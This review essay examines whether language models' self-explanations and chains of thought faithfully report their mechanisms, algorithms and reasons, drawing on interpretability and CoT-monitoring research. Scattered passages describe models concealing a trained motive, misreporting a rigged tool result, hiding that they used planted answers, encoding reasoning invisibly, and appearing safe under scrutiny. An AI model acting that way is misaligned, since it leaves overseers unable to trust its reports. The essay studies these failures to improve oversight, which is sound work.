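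It is also debatable whether these are self-reports, because the researchers kept the model under study fixed and trained a copy of it, feeding the copy an activation as though it were a word in the prompt. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this is self-explanation only in a loose sense. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes a more literal attempt, in which the model does not receive its activation as input. The model learns to complete sentences such as "The neuron activation of N10.24 at token 'hello' is", and must identify the neuron and token from the text alone.

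### Li's definition of introspection

In *Introspective Interpretability* (2026), Belinda Li, who led the training study, proposes a definition of introspection for this kind of work. Under this definition, a model is introspective if it shows "privileged, causal self-consistency" between its explanations of itself and its mechanisms or behaviour. Li's example is a medical model that diagnoses acid reflux, in this case because the user suggested it.

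*Self-consistency* requires the model's descriptions of itself to be accurate, so it would have to report that the suggestion influenced the diagnosis. *Causality* requires the description and the thing described to change together. If developers train the model to ignore suggestions, its reports should change to match, and if they train it to say that it ignores suggestions, it should start ignoring them. *Privileged access* requires the model to explain itself better than another model could with the same resources and access to the first model's inputs and outputs. Without this condition, a model could pass by running itself with and without the suggestion and noting the difference, which an outsider could also do.

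A report needs to meet only the self-consistency condition to be faithful in the sense of accurate. A model's own description is no less true if an outsider can describe the model equally well. Li's definition covers both mechanisms and behaviour, so it does not favour the strict view.

Privileged access matters in practice because without it, overseers might as well ask a different model. Li and colleagues found some evidence for it. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored at most 74.1 on the smaller Llama's features, slightly below the smaller model itself. Self-explanation also needed less data. With 0.8 percent of the training features, the smaller Llama reached 71 to 89 percent of its final scores, depending on the measure. Qwen reached 24 to 66 percent of its final scores on the same task, and those final scores were lower than Llama's.

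But close relatives of Llama-3.1-8B described its features as well as it did, with scores of 77.0 and 77.1. When the researchers repeated the experiment on Google's Gemma-2-9B, its chat-trained version scored 57 at describing Gemma-2-9B's features, while Gemma-2-9B itself scored 43. In general, explainers did better the more their activations resembled those of the model they were explaining. The advantage therefore seems to come largely from a shared activation format, which relatives also have, rather than from being the same model.

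Other results are less favourable. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that when Qwen and Llama were trained to predict their own behaviour and each other's, each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. Because the predictions were about behaviour, this does not contradict the patching results, but it fits poorly with the large advantage that Li and colleagues found on hints. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites evidence on both sides. Models sometimes detect when researchers inject a concept into their activations, but they are no better at predicting their own temperature (a setting for how random their output is) than at predicting other models'. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) adds that an accurate explanation of behaviour may not require access to activations.

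### Explanations that follow behaviour

Training a model to explain itself can change the model. The training labels describe how it behaved before training, so a model that learns them perfectly may accurately explain its earlier behavior but not its current behavior. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found in *Introspective Coupling* that this need not happen.

They recorded how Qwen3-8B answered questions with and without a cue, such as a hint about the right answer, and used the answers to write labels of the form "the response would change to B" or "the response would not change". They then trained the model to minimise its error on these explanations plus a penalty of λ times its divergence from its original behaviour. The penalty slowed the drift in behaviour but did not stop it.

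Suppose the original model answered A with the hint and B without it, so the label is that removing the hint changes the answer to B. After training, the model answers B either way. It now tends to explain, correctly, that removing the hint would change nothing, even though this contradicts the original model's label. Guo and colleagues found that, on test questions where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanations matched its new behaviour in 79 percent of cases for hints. The figure was 82 percent for moral judgements of people's stories on Reddit, where the cue was a change in how the prompt framed the story, and 63 percent for refusals, where the cue was the user's stated role. With λ set to zero, explanations matched the old behaviour better than the new.

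One condition for coupling seems to be that the labels fit the model's current behaviour most of the time. When the researchers deliberately mixed in wrong labels, coupling appeared if at least 70 percent were right, and explanations failed at 60 percent or below. But coupling also survived when every label came from Llama, whose correct explanations agree with Qwen's only 53 percent of the time. This result is hard to reconcile with a simple threshold, and Guo and colleagues say their account of when coupling emerges is incomplete.

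The researchers also hypothesize that, to write its explanation, the model learns to reuse the computation that produces its answer. To test this, they patched activations at many positions and measured the effect on both the answer and the explanation. Patches that moved the answer tended to move the explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.527 in the model trained without the penalty. The link between answers and explanations also held for new behaviour. When the researchers taught the model answers to nonsense questions without teaching it to explain them, it still explained 90.5 percent correctly.

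These are fully self-reports, because the trained model is describing its own current behaviour. But they mention cues in the text rather than components, so on the strict view they would all be unfaithful. That verdict seems harsh given the patching result, which suggests that the components behind the answer also help produce the explanation, even though the explanation does not describe them. Whether a report must be grounded in this way is a separate question from what it must describe.

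### Putting activations into words

Models that learn from labels can learn only what researchers already know how to label. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way around this limit. A natural language autoencoder consists of two copies of the model being studied. One copy, the verbalizer, learns to turn an activation h into text. The other, the reconstructor, learns to turn that text back into an activation ĥ. Training reduces the squared distance between h and ĥ. If the reconstructor can recover the activation from the text alone, the text must contain much of the information in the activation.

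The researchers score the result by the fraction of variance explained, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8. This objective does not require readable text, and some early runs produced gibberish that the reconstructor could still use. They therefore first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude, which kept the later explanations in ordinary language.

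To check that the verbalizer's text reflects something the model uses, researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the line break, the text described a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the text, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

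In another case, Claude gave a misleading report. A user asked it to solve a sum with a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. Claude answered 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The verbalizer's text suggested that Claude had worked out 491 in advance and used that instead of the tool's result, and a separate trace of its features supported this.

The verbalizer also makes things up. For a passage about a Korean dynasty, it might name a king whom the passage never mentions. Its statements about general themes are more reliable than its details, and claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also warn that the verbalizer could infer things that the activation does not contain, and that their method cannot reveal which algorithm a model uses. The verbalizer's output describes what one activation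 encodes at one point, which is much less than the account of components that the strict view requires.

The text is also not a self-report. A separately trained copy produces it to describe the activations of another model, which has made no statement. The two models started with identical weights, and Li places explainers of this kind between purely external methods and introspective ones. But much of the method's appeal comes from the models being separate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a verbalizer may report an activation honestly even when the model it came from would lie. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on a model whose developers had trained it to conceal a motive. An automated auditor with the autoencoder discovered the motive in 12 to 15 percent of attempts without access to the training data. Auditors with other interpretability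 tools succeeded less than 3 percent of the time.

### Making behaviour fit the description

Models can learn to describe more than their mechanisms. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) classifies self-descriptions by what they describe and by whether they compare two cases or state a general property. The examples here are adapted from that paper.

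| Object | Comparison of two cases | General property |
|---|---|---|
| Internal mechanisms | Patching this activation changes my answer from France to Italy | This feature responds to city names |
| Behaviour | I would refuse this request but not that one | I am honest |
| Uncertainty | I am surer of this answer than of that one | I get about 70 percent of maths questions right |
| Weights | Training on this text instead of that one would make me blunter | Training on this dataset makes me more formal |

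Only the top row contains mechanism reports. A defender of the strict view need not call the other rows unfaithful, since a claim about a system's success rate in maths, for example, is not meant to explain how the system reached an answer. Statements such as "I would have refused without the user's stated role" are harder for this view to handle, because they explain an output without describing components.

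Pres and colleagues propose training all of these in the same way. A function φ is 0 when a description fits what the model does and −1 when it does not, and training maximizes its average value. For a patching report, φ depends on whether the description explains how the swap changed the output.

Developers can raise φ by changing a model's self-description to fit the model, or by changing the model to fit the description. Most work so far takes the first approach. Pres and colleagues also recommend the second, which they call self-alignment. Models' self-descriptions often include good traits that their behaviour does not show, and developers could train the models to show those traits.

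Developers could make Claude's story about carrying the 1 true by training Claude to carry the 1. The story would then be true of later sums but still false of the original sum, 36 + 59. Li hopes that training in both directions would encourage models to rely on mechanisms that people can describe. But a model's outputs can fit a description even when its mechanism does not, as Claude's correct sums already fit the school method. To satisfy the strict view, developers would have to compare the description with the model's components, not just its answers.

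Pres and colleagues mention the risks that a model could avoid contradicting itself by becoming uselessly cautious, or could learn a coherent policy of appearing safe under scrutiny. They argue that models able to describe their own behaviour reliably would still probably be easier to oversee.

### Objections to the strict view

Few overseers could use a report that met the strict standard. A list of neurons would not help a doctor understand why a model diagnosed acid reflux, and Li accepts that explanations at that level would not help most users. But a report's usefulness is separate from its truth. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary heat maps helped users while misrepresenting the model, and a circuit diagram can be accurate even if only engineers understand it. Li also suggests that a model could give experts a neuron-level explanation and everyone else a summary. But this creates a problem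 for the strict view. If the summary is faithful because it follows from the detailed report, then a report can be faithful without describing components. If the summary is not faithful, most overseers will never read a faithful report.

Mechanism reports also depend on the interpretability methods behind their labels. When Li and colleagues reviewed 100 feature descriptions that their judge had scored at zero, they attributed 43.5 percent of the failures to poor labels and about 27 percent to clear mistakes by the trained model. In one case, a feature was active on phrases like "rather than" and "not". The database labelled it as technical terms about computation, while the trained model correctly described it as phrases that mark a comparison or contrast.

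That example also suggests a reply, since the trained model had learned to outperform its label. On the simulator test, its descriptions scored slightly higher overall than the database's, at 45 against 43. Patching labels are safer still because they record an experiment's result rather than someone's interpretation of a feature. But an overseer who has only the report cannot tell whether it is good. Li and colleagues and Guo and colleagues both see trained self-reports as a complement to direct study of the internals, and Li and colleagues want them checked by more rigorous methods whenever the stakes are high. In those cases the overseer still needs the experiment, though the report can save work by suggesting where to look, as the verbalizer did with the rigged tool.

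The most serious objection is that a complete list of components might not explain the answer. If Claude had listed every feature active while it added 36 and 59, with each feature's strength and its effects on the others, the list could be accurate and a reader could still study it without noticing the two paths. Patching reports have a similar gap. If replacing an activation at "Paris" changes the answer from France to Italy, we learn where the model holds information about the city, but not how it gets from a city to a country.

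A mechanism report can meet this objection if it includes what each group of components represents and how the groups combine, as in Lindsey and colleagues' trace of the sum, instead of only a list of components. But it is then an algorithm report, because the explanation depends on what each group does and not on which features are in it. If one group of features estimates the sum and another finds the last digit, the explanation would still hold if different features did the same jobs.

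## Reports of the algorithm

An algorithm report states which representations a system used and which steps it took, in what order. Suppose a model solves "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, what is A?" and reports that it found B and then added 1. This is true only if one of the model's internal states represented B's value, 5, a later state represented 6, and the later state depended on the earlier one. The same report would be false of a model that recalled the answer to the whole problem, even though B does equal 5. The report doesn't have to specify which features encoded the 5, so it could be true of two models with different circuits.

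### Two adders

Two hypothetical machines add pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99. The first adds the ones, carries a 1 if the result is above 9, and then adds the tens. The second cuts a strip of paper for each number, one millimetre per unit, lays the strips end to end against a ruler and reads off the total. Both always give the right total and print the explanation "I added the ones, carried if necessary and added the tens." This explanation is true only of the first machine. In Pylyshyn's terms, the machines are weakly but not strongly equivalent.

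A shopkeeper who only adds two small prices has no reason to care about the difference, because someone could check all 10,000 possible pairs. The explanation is also a good lesson in addition, regardless of which machine prints it.

The difference matters to an engineer who has to extend or repair the machines. To add longer numbers, the first machine only needs to repeat its carrying step, while the second needs a longer ruler. If the first machine drops the carry in 36 + 59, it prints 85, which is wrong by ten. If the second cuts a strip slightly short, it prints 94. An engineer who believed the second machine's explanation would look for a fault in a carrying mechanism it doesn't have. Someone overseeing a language model is more like the engineer than the shopkeeper, because nobody can check every input the model might receive.

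### When the written steps are the procedure

Both machines print their explanation after the total, as Claude did when it explained its own sum. A chain of thought can instead be part of the procedure, like the figures someone writes down while doing long division, because a model may need the written steps to reach its answer. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can perform. Later passes can read cached activations from earlier ones, but the first layers of the next pass can't use a result that emerges only in the last layers unless the model writes it down. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, therefore calls the written text a bottleneck through which any long calculation has to pass.

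A model that writes out steps before its answer may not need them. It may already have the answer when it finishes reading the question, write out a textbook derivation anyway, and then give the same answer it would have given without the derivation. In that case the model is reciting the steps, just as it would be in an explanation written after the answer.

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, tested which of these happens in arithmetic. They gave nine open models problems like the one about A and B, with up to three steps and sometimes an equation that the answer didn't require. Three worked examples showed the models the format. The researchers then trained probes on 10,000 problems to read each variable's value from the activations at each token position and layer, and tested the probes on 2,000 others with different sums.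 They counted a value as computed once a probe could read it with more than 90 percent accuracy.

For "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3", the best probe on Qwen2.5-7B read A correctly only 17.9 percent of the time before the chain began, and B about half the time. During the chain, accuracy rose above 97 percent for both, and B became readable before A. When a problem included a variable that the answer didn't require, no probe read that variable with more than 44 percent accuracy, so the model may not have computed it.

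A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Kudo and colleagues also patched activations from one problem into another, one equation and four layers at a time, keeping the surrounding text fixed. Patching the later part of the chain often changed the final answer, while patching the question had little effect. The 5 in "B = 5" depended on the "2 + 3" that Qwen had just written in its chain, and hardly at all on the "2 + 3" in the question. In some other models, the question also had a weak influence.

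This is unusually direct evidence for an algorithm report, because it covers the representations, their order and whether one depends on another. Kudo and colleagues used artificial problems in a format they chose, and they limit their conclusion to that setting. Some of the computation also seems to start before the chain does. In one larger Qwen model, a probe could already read B in 67 percent of cases at that point.

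The chain is accurate only down to a certain level of detail. It includes the step 2 + 3 = 5 but doesn't describe how the model computes that sum within a single forward pass. The model could use two parallel paths, as Claude did with its sum. The chain can also omit part of the computation. When the small model Llama3.2-3B wrote a wrong value, the probes often detected the right one at an earlier token.

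### The first tests

In 2023, researchers tested a model's chain of thought mainly by damaging it and checking whether the answer changed. Lanham, Chen and colleagues ran the best-known series of these tests at Anthropic, reported in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), using a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Each test checks for one way the written steps could differ from the procedure that produced the answer.

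| Change to the chain | Problem it could reveal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cut it short after each sentence and ask for the answer | The model has already settled on its answer | Large differences between tasks |
| Insert a mistake and let the model continue | The model ignores what it has written | Almost the same ranking of tasks |
| Replace it with rows of dots | The model only needs the extra passes, and computes something it doesn't write | No gain in accuracy from the dots |
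| Reword it | The wording contains a hidden code | Accuracy almost unchanged |

The chain of thought changed the answer more than 60 percent of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10 percent of the time on three sets of school science questions. On seven of the eight tasks, it changed the answers of a model with 13 billion weights more often than those of the model with 175 billion. Lanham and colleagues also tested sums of 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers. The larger the model and the shorter the sum, the more often the model gave the same answer with and without a chain, probably because a large model could do short sums without writing anything.

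These tests measure how much the answer depends on the text. Lanham and colleagues acknowledged that they had no independent access to the model's real reasoning, and that a chain of thought written after the model has reached an answer could still be accurate. They saw the tests as ways to rule out particular failures.

Lanham and colleagues looked for evidence that models use filler text to do unwritten computation and found none, but this result no longer holds for newer models. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer fairly easy competition maths problems immediately, without written reasoning. Adding meaningless filler text before the answer raised its score from 45 to 51 percent. The model evidently used the filler tokens for computation that appears nowhere in the text.

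### Dependence is not accuracy

Nostalgebraist argues that tests like these measure whether the answer depends only on the chain, as in the causal diagram *question → chain → answer*. On this view, such dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for the chain to reflect how the model reached its answer, which is what we want to know.

The answer's dependence on the chain is neither necessary nor sufficient for the chain to be an accurate report. The model might work out the answer while reading the question, then use that result to write both an accurate chain and the answer (*chain ← reasoning → answer*). Changing the chain would then leave the answer unchanged, but the chain would still be a true record. The model could also write a chain that argues for A on one ground while its wording secretly encodes another. The answer would then depend entirely on the chain, but the visible argument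 would be a false report. Since the steps can also be made up and have no effect on the answer, all four combinations of dependence and accuracy are possible.

| Causal structure | Answer depends only on the chain? | Chain reflects the reasoning? |
|---|---|---|
| question → chain → answer, through what the steps say | Yes | Yes |
| chain ← reasoning → answer, with an accurate chain | No | Yes |
| question → chain → answer, through a hidden code | Yes | No |
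| chain ← question → answer, with invented steps | No | No |

Nostalgebraist also objects that the tests can count a truthful answer as unfaithful. Suppose an experimenter asks you which language most people in Paris speak, then takes control of your voice and makes you say that everyone in France speaks Italian. You regain control just before the last word of the answer. If you say "French", you tell the truth but contradict what you were made to say, so the experimenter would call you unfaithful. A large model that ignores an obvious mistake in its chain of thought may be doing the same. Nostalgebraist later withdrew the essay's account of a different experiment, which used planted hints, but kept the conclusion.

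The logical point is correct, but it gives us no reason to think that a particular chain is accurate. If a model can answer without its chain, researchers can't tell whether the chain is a true record or an invented one by damaging it. Claude's false story about carrying the 1 also had no effect on its first answer. To tell the difference, researchers need evidence about the intermediate steps, such as the evidence Kudo and colleagues got from probes and swaps.

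Some researchers still define faithfulness so that the answer must depend on the chain. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) requires the information that matters in the prompt to reach the answer through the chain. The chain must be necessary, so that altering it changes the answer, and it must be sufficient and complete. The paper points out that a chain can meet one of these conditions and fail another. For example, it can be necessary and still leave out something in the prompt that mattered. This definition would count nostalgebraist's accurate but unused record as unfaithful. That is a reasonable choice for people who monitor chains, since they want a model that can't reach its answer without going through the text, but this requirement makes the arrangement safer without making the report more accurate.

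### The case against reading the chain

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* takes a much less favourable view of written reasoning. It requires a chain to be sound, to affect the answer and to disclose every relevant factor that affected it. The first requirement is an odd one for faithfulness, since a chain that sets out a bad argument is accurate if the model relied on that argument. The evidence about the other two is more troubling.

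In the paper's example of a silent correction, a model calculating the perimeter of a triangle writes that the longest side is 16, then adds 13 to the other two sides. The final answer is right, but no written step produces the 13. Models also solve hard competition problems by making leaps that no competent mathematician would make, apparently because they have another route to the answer. A reader can notice the gap left by a silent correction, but a shortcut hidden under a smooth derivation leaves no visible gap.

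The paper also argues that the mismatch is built into the architecture. A network can follow several routes to an answer at once, as in the √144 example, but a written chain can describe at most one of them. If researchers block one route, the network may use another, which would explain why deleting a step often doesn't change the answer.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that this shows chains are incomplete, not that they are unfaithful. They replaced chains that a standard test had classed as unfaithful for not mentioning a planted hint with three dots. In many settings, this changed more than a fifth of the answers, and in one it changed 60 percent. The chains in those cases were affecting the answer even though they omitted the hint. But replacing many other chains made no difference, and most of the experiments used small models.

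The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* counts a chain whose steps affect the answer as an improvement even if other steps are missing, and it doesn't require the chain to match the computation item by item. Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that every chain is faithful. For an algorithm report, it matters whether the omitted route contributed to the answer alongside the reported one or produced it alone. If the model calculated √144 as it wrote and also recalled the answer, a report of the calculation is true but incomplete. The same report is false if the model only recalled the answer and the calculation had no influence.

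### Do models follow the structures they write?

Some developers have models fill in a checklist or a marking scheme before they decide, so that a person, such as a doctor reviewing a diagnostic checklist, can correct an entry and change the outcome. Such corrections only work if the model bases its decision on the entries. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, tested twelve open models on four tasks in which the entries strictly determine the right decision. In one task, the model marks a chemistry answer by filling in a list of true-or-false items, each worth a set number of points, then giving the total. If someone flips an item, there is exactly one correct new total.

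The researchers measured how often a model's decision followed from its own structure. They then edited the structure, asked again, and measured how often the decisions followed from it both before and after the edit. On three of the four tasks, this second rate was on average about 18 to 23 percentage points lower. The largest model, with 235 billion weights, had one of the biggest drops. In one task, it had to trace each variable in a short computer program and then predict the program's output. Its prediction matched its own trace 74 percent of the time, but its predictions matched the trace both before and after the edit only 16 percent of the time. The model could probably work out the output from the program itself, so it had little need for the trace.

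This resembles the Paris case, because the edited trace contradicts a program that the model can still read. But two other results don't fit that explanation well. Somov and colleagues told some models that the structure might have been changed and that they should treat it as the ultimate truth. That should remove the conflict, but it didn't reliably help. One eight-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 52 to 63 percent on the chemistry task but fell from 31 to 21 percent on fact-checking. They also compared edits that introduced an error with edits that corrected one. If models resisted edits because the edits were false, they should have followed the corrections more often, but most followed the errors more often. The comparison is not quite fair, because the corrections came from problems that the model had already got wrong and that may have been harder for it.

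The gap almost disappeared when the models could pass the structure to an external tool that calculated the decision. Somov and colleagues take this as a sign that much of the failure came from difficulty with the calculation, though they also think that capable models were bypassing the program traces. But with the tool, the model only has to copy the structure correctly. The decision then follows from the checklist because the developers designed the system that way. This may be the better solution for an overseer, since it makes the report about the last step true without anyone having to find out how the model would have calculated the decision itself.

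Training can also make a model look more faithful than it is. After the researchers trained the same Qwen model to follow edited structures, its fact-checking verdicts agreed with its checklists 93 percent of the time, up from 72 percent, but the share of verdicts that were right both before and after an edit stayed at about 30 percent. An overseer who only compared checklists with verdicts would have seen a large improvement.

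### Computations too long to do silently

In all of these experiments, models depended least on written steps when they could reach the answer without them. This suggests looking at tasks where they cannot. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) summarises an experiment in which METR, an organisation that assesses risks from AI systems, gave models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. When a model needed a chain of thought to use a clue, the chain almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to tell that the model had used it.

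Under a strict standard of faithfulness, a chain of thought must say that the clue determined the answer and describe how. Under a relaxed standard, it only needs to contain enough for a reader to work out that the model used the clue. Suppose the clue is an answer in a simple cipher, and the model decodes it letter by letter but then credits its knowledge of chemistry. The chain fails the strict standard because it gives a false account of where the answer came from, but it meets the relaxed one because a reader can see the decoding. METR's result supports the relaxed standard.

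*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) replicates and extends this kind of finding across eleven models. It describes an earlier experiment by Emmons and colleagues, who planted wrong answers in difficult science questions given to Google's Gemini models. The models often adopted a wrong answer that was stated outright and concealed that they had. When they had to work out the wrong answer from a rule, they adopted it little more often than chance differences would explain, and they often wrote out the working when they did. They could not reliably work out the answer without writing.

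An overseer can therefore expect to find steps of a long computation in the text. The written steps may be incomplete, and the model may describe the computation wrongly, but any steps it couldn't do silently have to be visible somewhere, unless it has learned to encode them in innocent-looking words. A computation short enough to fit into a forward pass doesn't have to appear in the text at all. Claude added 36 and 59 without writing anything, so its explanation didn't have to reflect the method it used.

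How much a model can do silently therefore matters, and the amount is growing. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould, Woodruff et al.) tested 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, on 43 sets of tasks without letting them reason in writing, and measured difficulty by how long a task typically takes a person. GPT-5.5 succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about three minutes. The task length at which models succeed half the time has doubled roughly every year. If the trend continues, it will reach about seven minutes by 2028 and 25 by 2030, though the data fit a doubling time of anything from under six months to nearly two years.

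Ward and colleagues measured what models could do without writing out their reasoning. This doesn't show how much models conceal, since some write out reasoning they don't need. They consider their figures a lower limit, because a reasoning model forced to answer at once may perform worse than it could. They think three minutes is probably too short for elaborate long-term scheming, but it may be enough for a model to decide whether to comply with an instruction or whether its situation looks like a test.

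## Reports of reasons

A reasons report names the considerations a system acted on. Suppose a model advises a bank to refuse a loan and explains that the applicant has missed three payments. If the bank's records confirm this, the missed payments are a reason that would justify the advice, even if the model never processed that part of the file. If the model did process it and counted the missed payments against the loan, the model also had that reason, but it could still have advised refusal because of the applicant's postcode. The report is true only if the model acted on the missed payments, and the bank can't find that out from its records.

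### Reasons as causes

Donald Davidson, an American philosopher, gave the best-known account of acting on a reason in a 1963 essay, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). On this account, anyone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude, such as a desire or a sense of duty, towards actions of a certain kind and believes that their action is of that kind. Davidson calls this pair the primary reason. In one of his examples, a man who exercises wants to lose weight and thinks exercise will help.

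A man might want to lose weight but exercise only because he likes the company at the gym. His desire to lose weight is a reason to exercise, and it justifies the exercise even though he isn't acting on it. To say that he exercised *because* he wanted to lose weight, we have to add something. Davidson argues that we have to add causation, and that the primary reason for an action is its cause.

When Davidson wrote, many philosophers thought that reasons explain an action by fitting it into a familiar pattern, not by causing it. When we learn that a driver raised his arm to signal a turn, we see the movement as part of the practice of driving. Davidson agrees that this redescription is helpful. But a driver who is approaching a turn, and who knows that he ought to signal, might raise his arm to wave to a friend. The surroundings are the same in both cases, so they can't explain why he raised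 it. Davidson's case that reasons are causes rests partly on the lack of any other satisfactory account of the "because" in "he raised his arm because he wanted to signal".

A reason also explains an action only under some descriptions. Davidson imagines flipping a switch to turn on the light and unknowingly alerting a prowler. This is one action, but wanting light was the reason for flipping the switch, not for alerting the prowler. Similarly, a model's advice to refuse a loan may also keep a poor district short of credit, but a true report of the model's reason for advising refusal need not mention the district.

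Causation is not enough, however. Davidson showed this in a 1973 essay with the example of a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The want and the belief so unnerve him that he loosens his hold. They caused him to do it and would have explained it if it had been deliberate, but they weren't his reason for doing it. A reason has to cause an action in the right way, and Davidson despaired of spelling out what that way is.

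A language model could produce an answer much as the climber lost his grip. Its chain of thought might argue for option B and mention B a dozen times, and the repetition alone might make the model more likely to answer B. The arguments would be among the causes of the answer, since they are why B appears so often, but the model would not have answered B for the reasons they give. An experimenter could test for this by keeping every mention of B and replacing the arguments with irrelevant ones.

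All this assumes that a model can act on reasons. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) denies this, arguing that models pick between alternatives by likelihood or a scoring procedure, without recognising anything as a reason. But likelihood describes only how a model picks its next word, not what made that word likely. The word might have been likely because the model represented the missed payments as grounds for refusal.

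*Against Coercion* (2026) argues that current models already respond to reasons to some extent. It uses a weak standard from the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, which requires that in at least one alternative situation, the agent's mechanism would recognise a sufficient reason to act otherwise and act on it. A model that withdraws its advice when the bank admits a clerical error seems to pass. A spreadsheet that counts missed payments seems to pass too, unless recognising a reason takes more than changing the output when the input changes.

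### Reasons as patterns

Dennett thought we could attribute reasons to a system without first finding them inside it. We can predict what a thing will do from its physical make-up or from its design, as when we rely on an alarm clock. Dennett's *intentional stance* is a third method. An observer treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants. We do this when we predict that a bird will fly off because it has seen the cat. For Dennett, a system has those beliefs and desires if this method predicts its behaviour well where simpler methods fail. On this view, a report of reasons is true if it fits the best rational pattern in the system's behaviour.

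This standard requires the pattern to cover what the system does in other cases too. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* describes a dilemma given to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, in which four men would die if a car kept going and four women would die if it swerved. The model chose not to swerve, explaining that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers reversed the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men. The stated principle fits only the first answer, while a preference for saving women fits both. An observer could conclude that the report was false without examining the model's activations, though two answers are weak evidence if the model's answers vary between runs.

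The philosopher Ned Block objected to views of this kind with an imaginary machine that works entirely by lookup. Its programmers have stored every sensible conversation up to a certain length. At each turn, the machine looks up the conversation so far and prints the next line. If you asked why it had recommended an Italian restaurant, it might print that you had said you disliked spicy food. Its behaviour fits the rational pattern perfectly, so its reports of reasons pass Dennett's test. But nothing in the machine compared restaurants with your tastes, so if anyone had that reason, it was the programmer who wrote the line.

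Nobody could build this machine. With 20 sensible replies at each of 100 turns, it would have to store about 10¹³⁰ conversations, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A defender of Dennett can therefore say that any machine small enough to exist must do something more like reasoning to behave this well. That makes the intentional stance a decent guide in practice, but it doesn't answer the objection to the definition, because small lookup tables are easy to build.

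A bank's program could use a table that stores a decision and a printed reason for every combination of five facts about an applicant. Changing the number of missed payments would make the program look up a different entry, so "because of the missed payments" would correctly name a fact that made a difference. But nothing in the table connects missed payments with the aim of avoiding bad debts, so Davidson would find no primary reason in it.

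### Reasons as commitments

Davidson and Dennett disagree about what makes a report of reasons true, but both treat it as a description. The philosopher Richard Moran holds that people who state their reasons are often committing themselves to something instead of observing it. Philosophers call such a statement an avowal. Sandis (2015), in *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons*, draws on Moran's view to argue that we know our reasons because it is up to us to weigh considerations and make up our own minds.

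A person who wonders whether she believes it will rain looks at the sky, not into her own mind. Keeling (2022), in *Believing for a Reason is (at Least) Nearly Self-Intimating*, extends this method to reasons. To find out why she believes it will rain, she considers what good reasons there are to believe it and names the grey clouds as her reason.

We can judge an avowal as we judge a promise, by whether the model keeps to it. If a model avows that it advises refusal because of missed payments, and the bank then finds that there were none, the model should withdraw the advice or admit to another reason. A user can check whether it does. But a model that keeps to a reason afterwards may not have acted on it when it gave the advice. Keeling's method is also risky when a model explains an answer it has already given, because looking for good reasons leads to the best available justification,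 regardless of what produced the answer.

Keeling accepts that people sometimes claim reasons they never acted on, but argues that normal adults can't have a reason that they are in no position to identify. On this view, an influence they are in no position to identify is merely a cause. Applied to language models, this view has the same drawback as any test based on what a system can report, because the less a model could report, the fewer reasons it would have to disclose.

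### People explaining their own choices

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe famous evidence that people's stated reasons can differ from the causes of their choices. Posing as consumer researchers, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when the interviewers asked for reasons, and virtually everyone denied that it might have had an effect when asked directly.

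In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words. Some pairs were meant to prompt particular answers in a later task. For example, "ocean-moon" was meant to prompt "Tide" when students had to name a detergent. On average, the pairs doubled the frequency of the intended answers, from 10 to 20 percent. Nearly all the students could recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave the pairs as a reason for their answers. They said, for example, that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mothers used it.

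Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their behavior by judging what would be a plausible cause, using theories about why people do things, rather than by observing what influenced them. As evidence, they pointed out that people who had only read a description of an experiment made predictions very similar to the participants' reports. Claude's story about carrying the 1 could have arisen in much the same way.

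People also report influences that had no effect, so mentioning an influence doesn't prove that it had one. In one study, people read a distressing passage from a novel, either with or without a description of a messy crib. Of those who read the description, 86 percent said it had increased the emotional impact, but those who read the version without it were equally moved. Nisbett and Wilson admit weaknesses in their studies, including that some of the people choosing stockings may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

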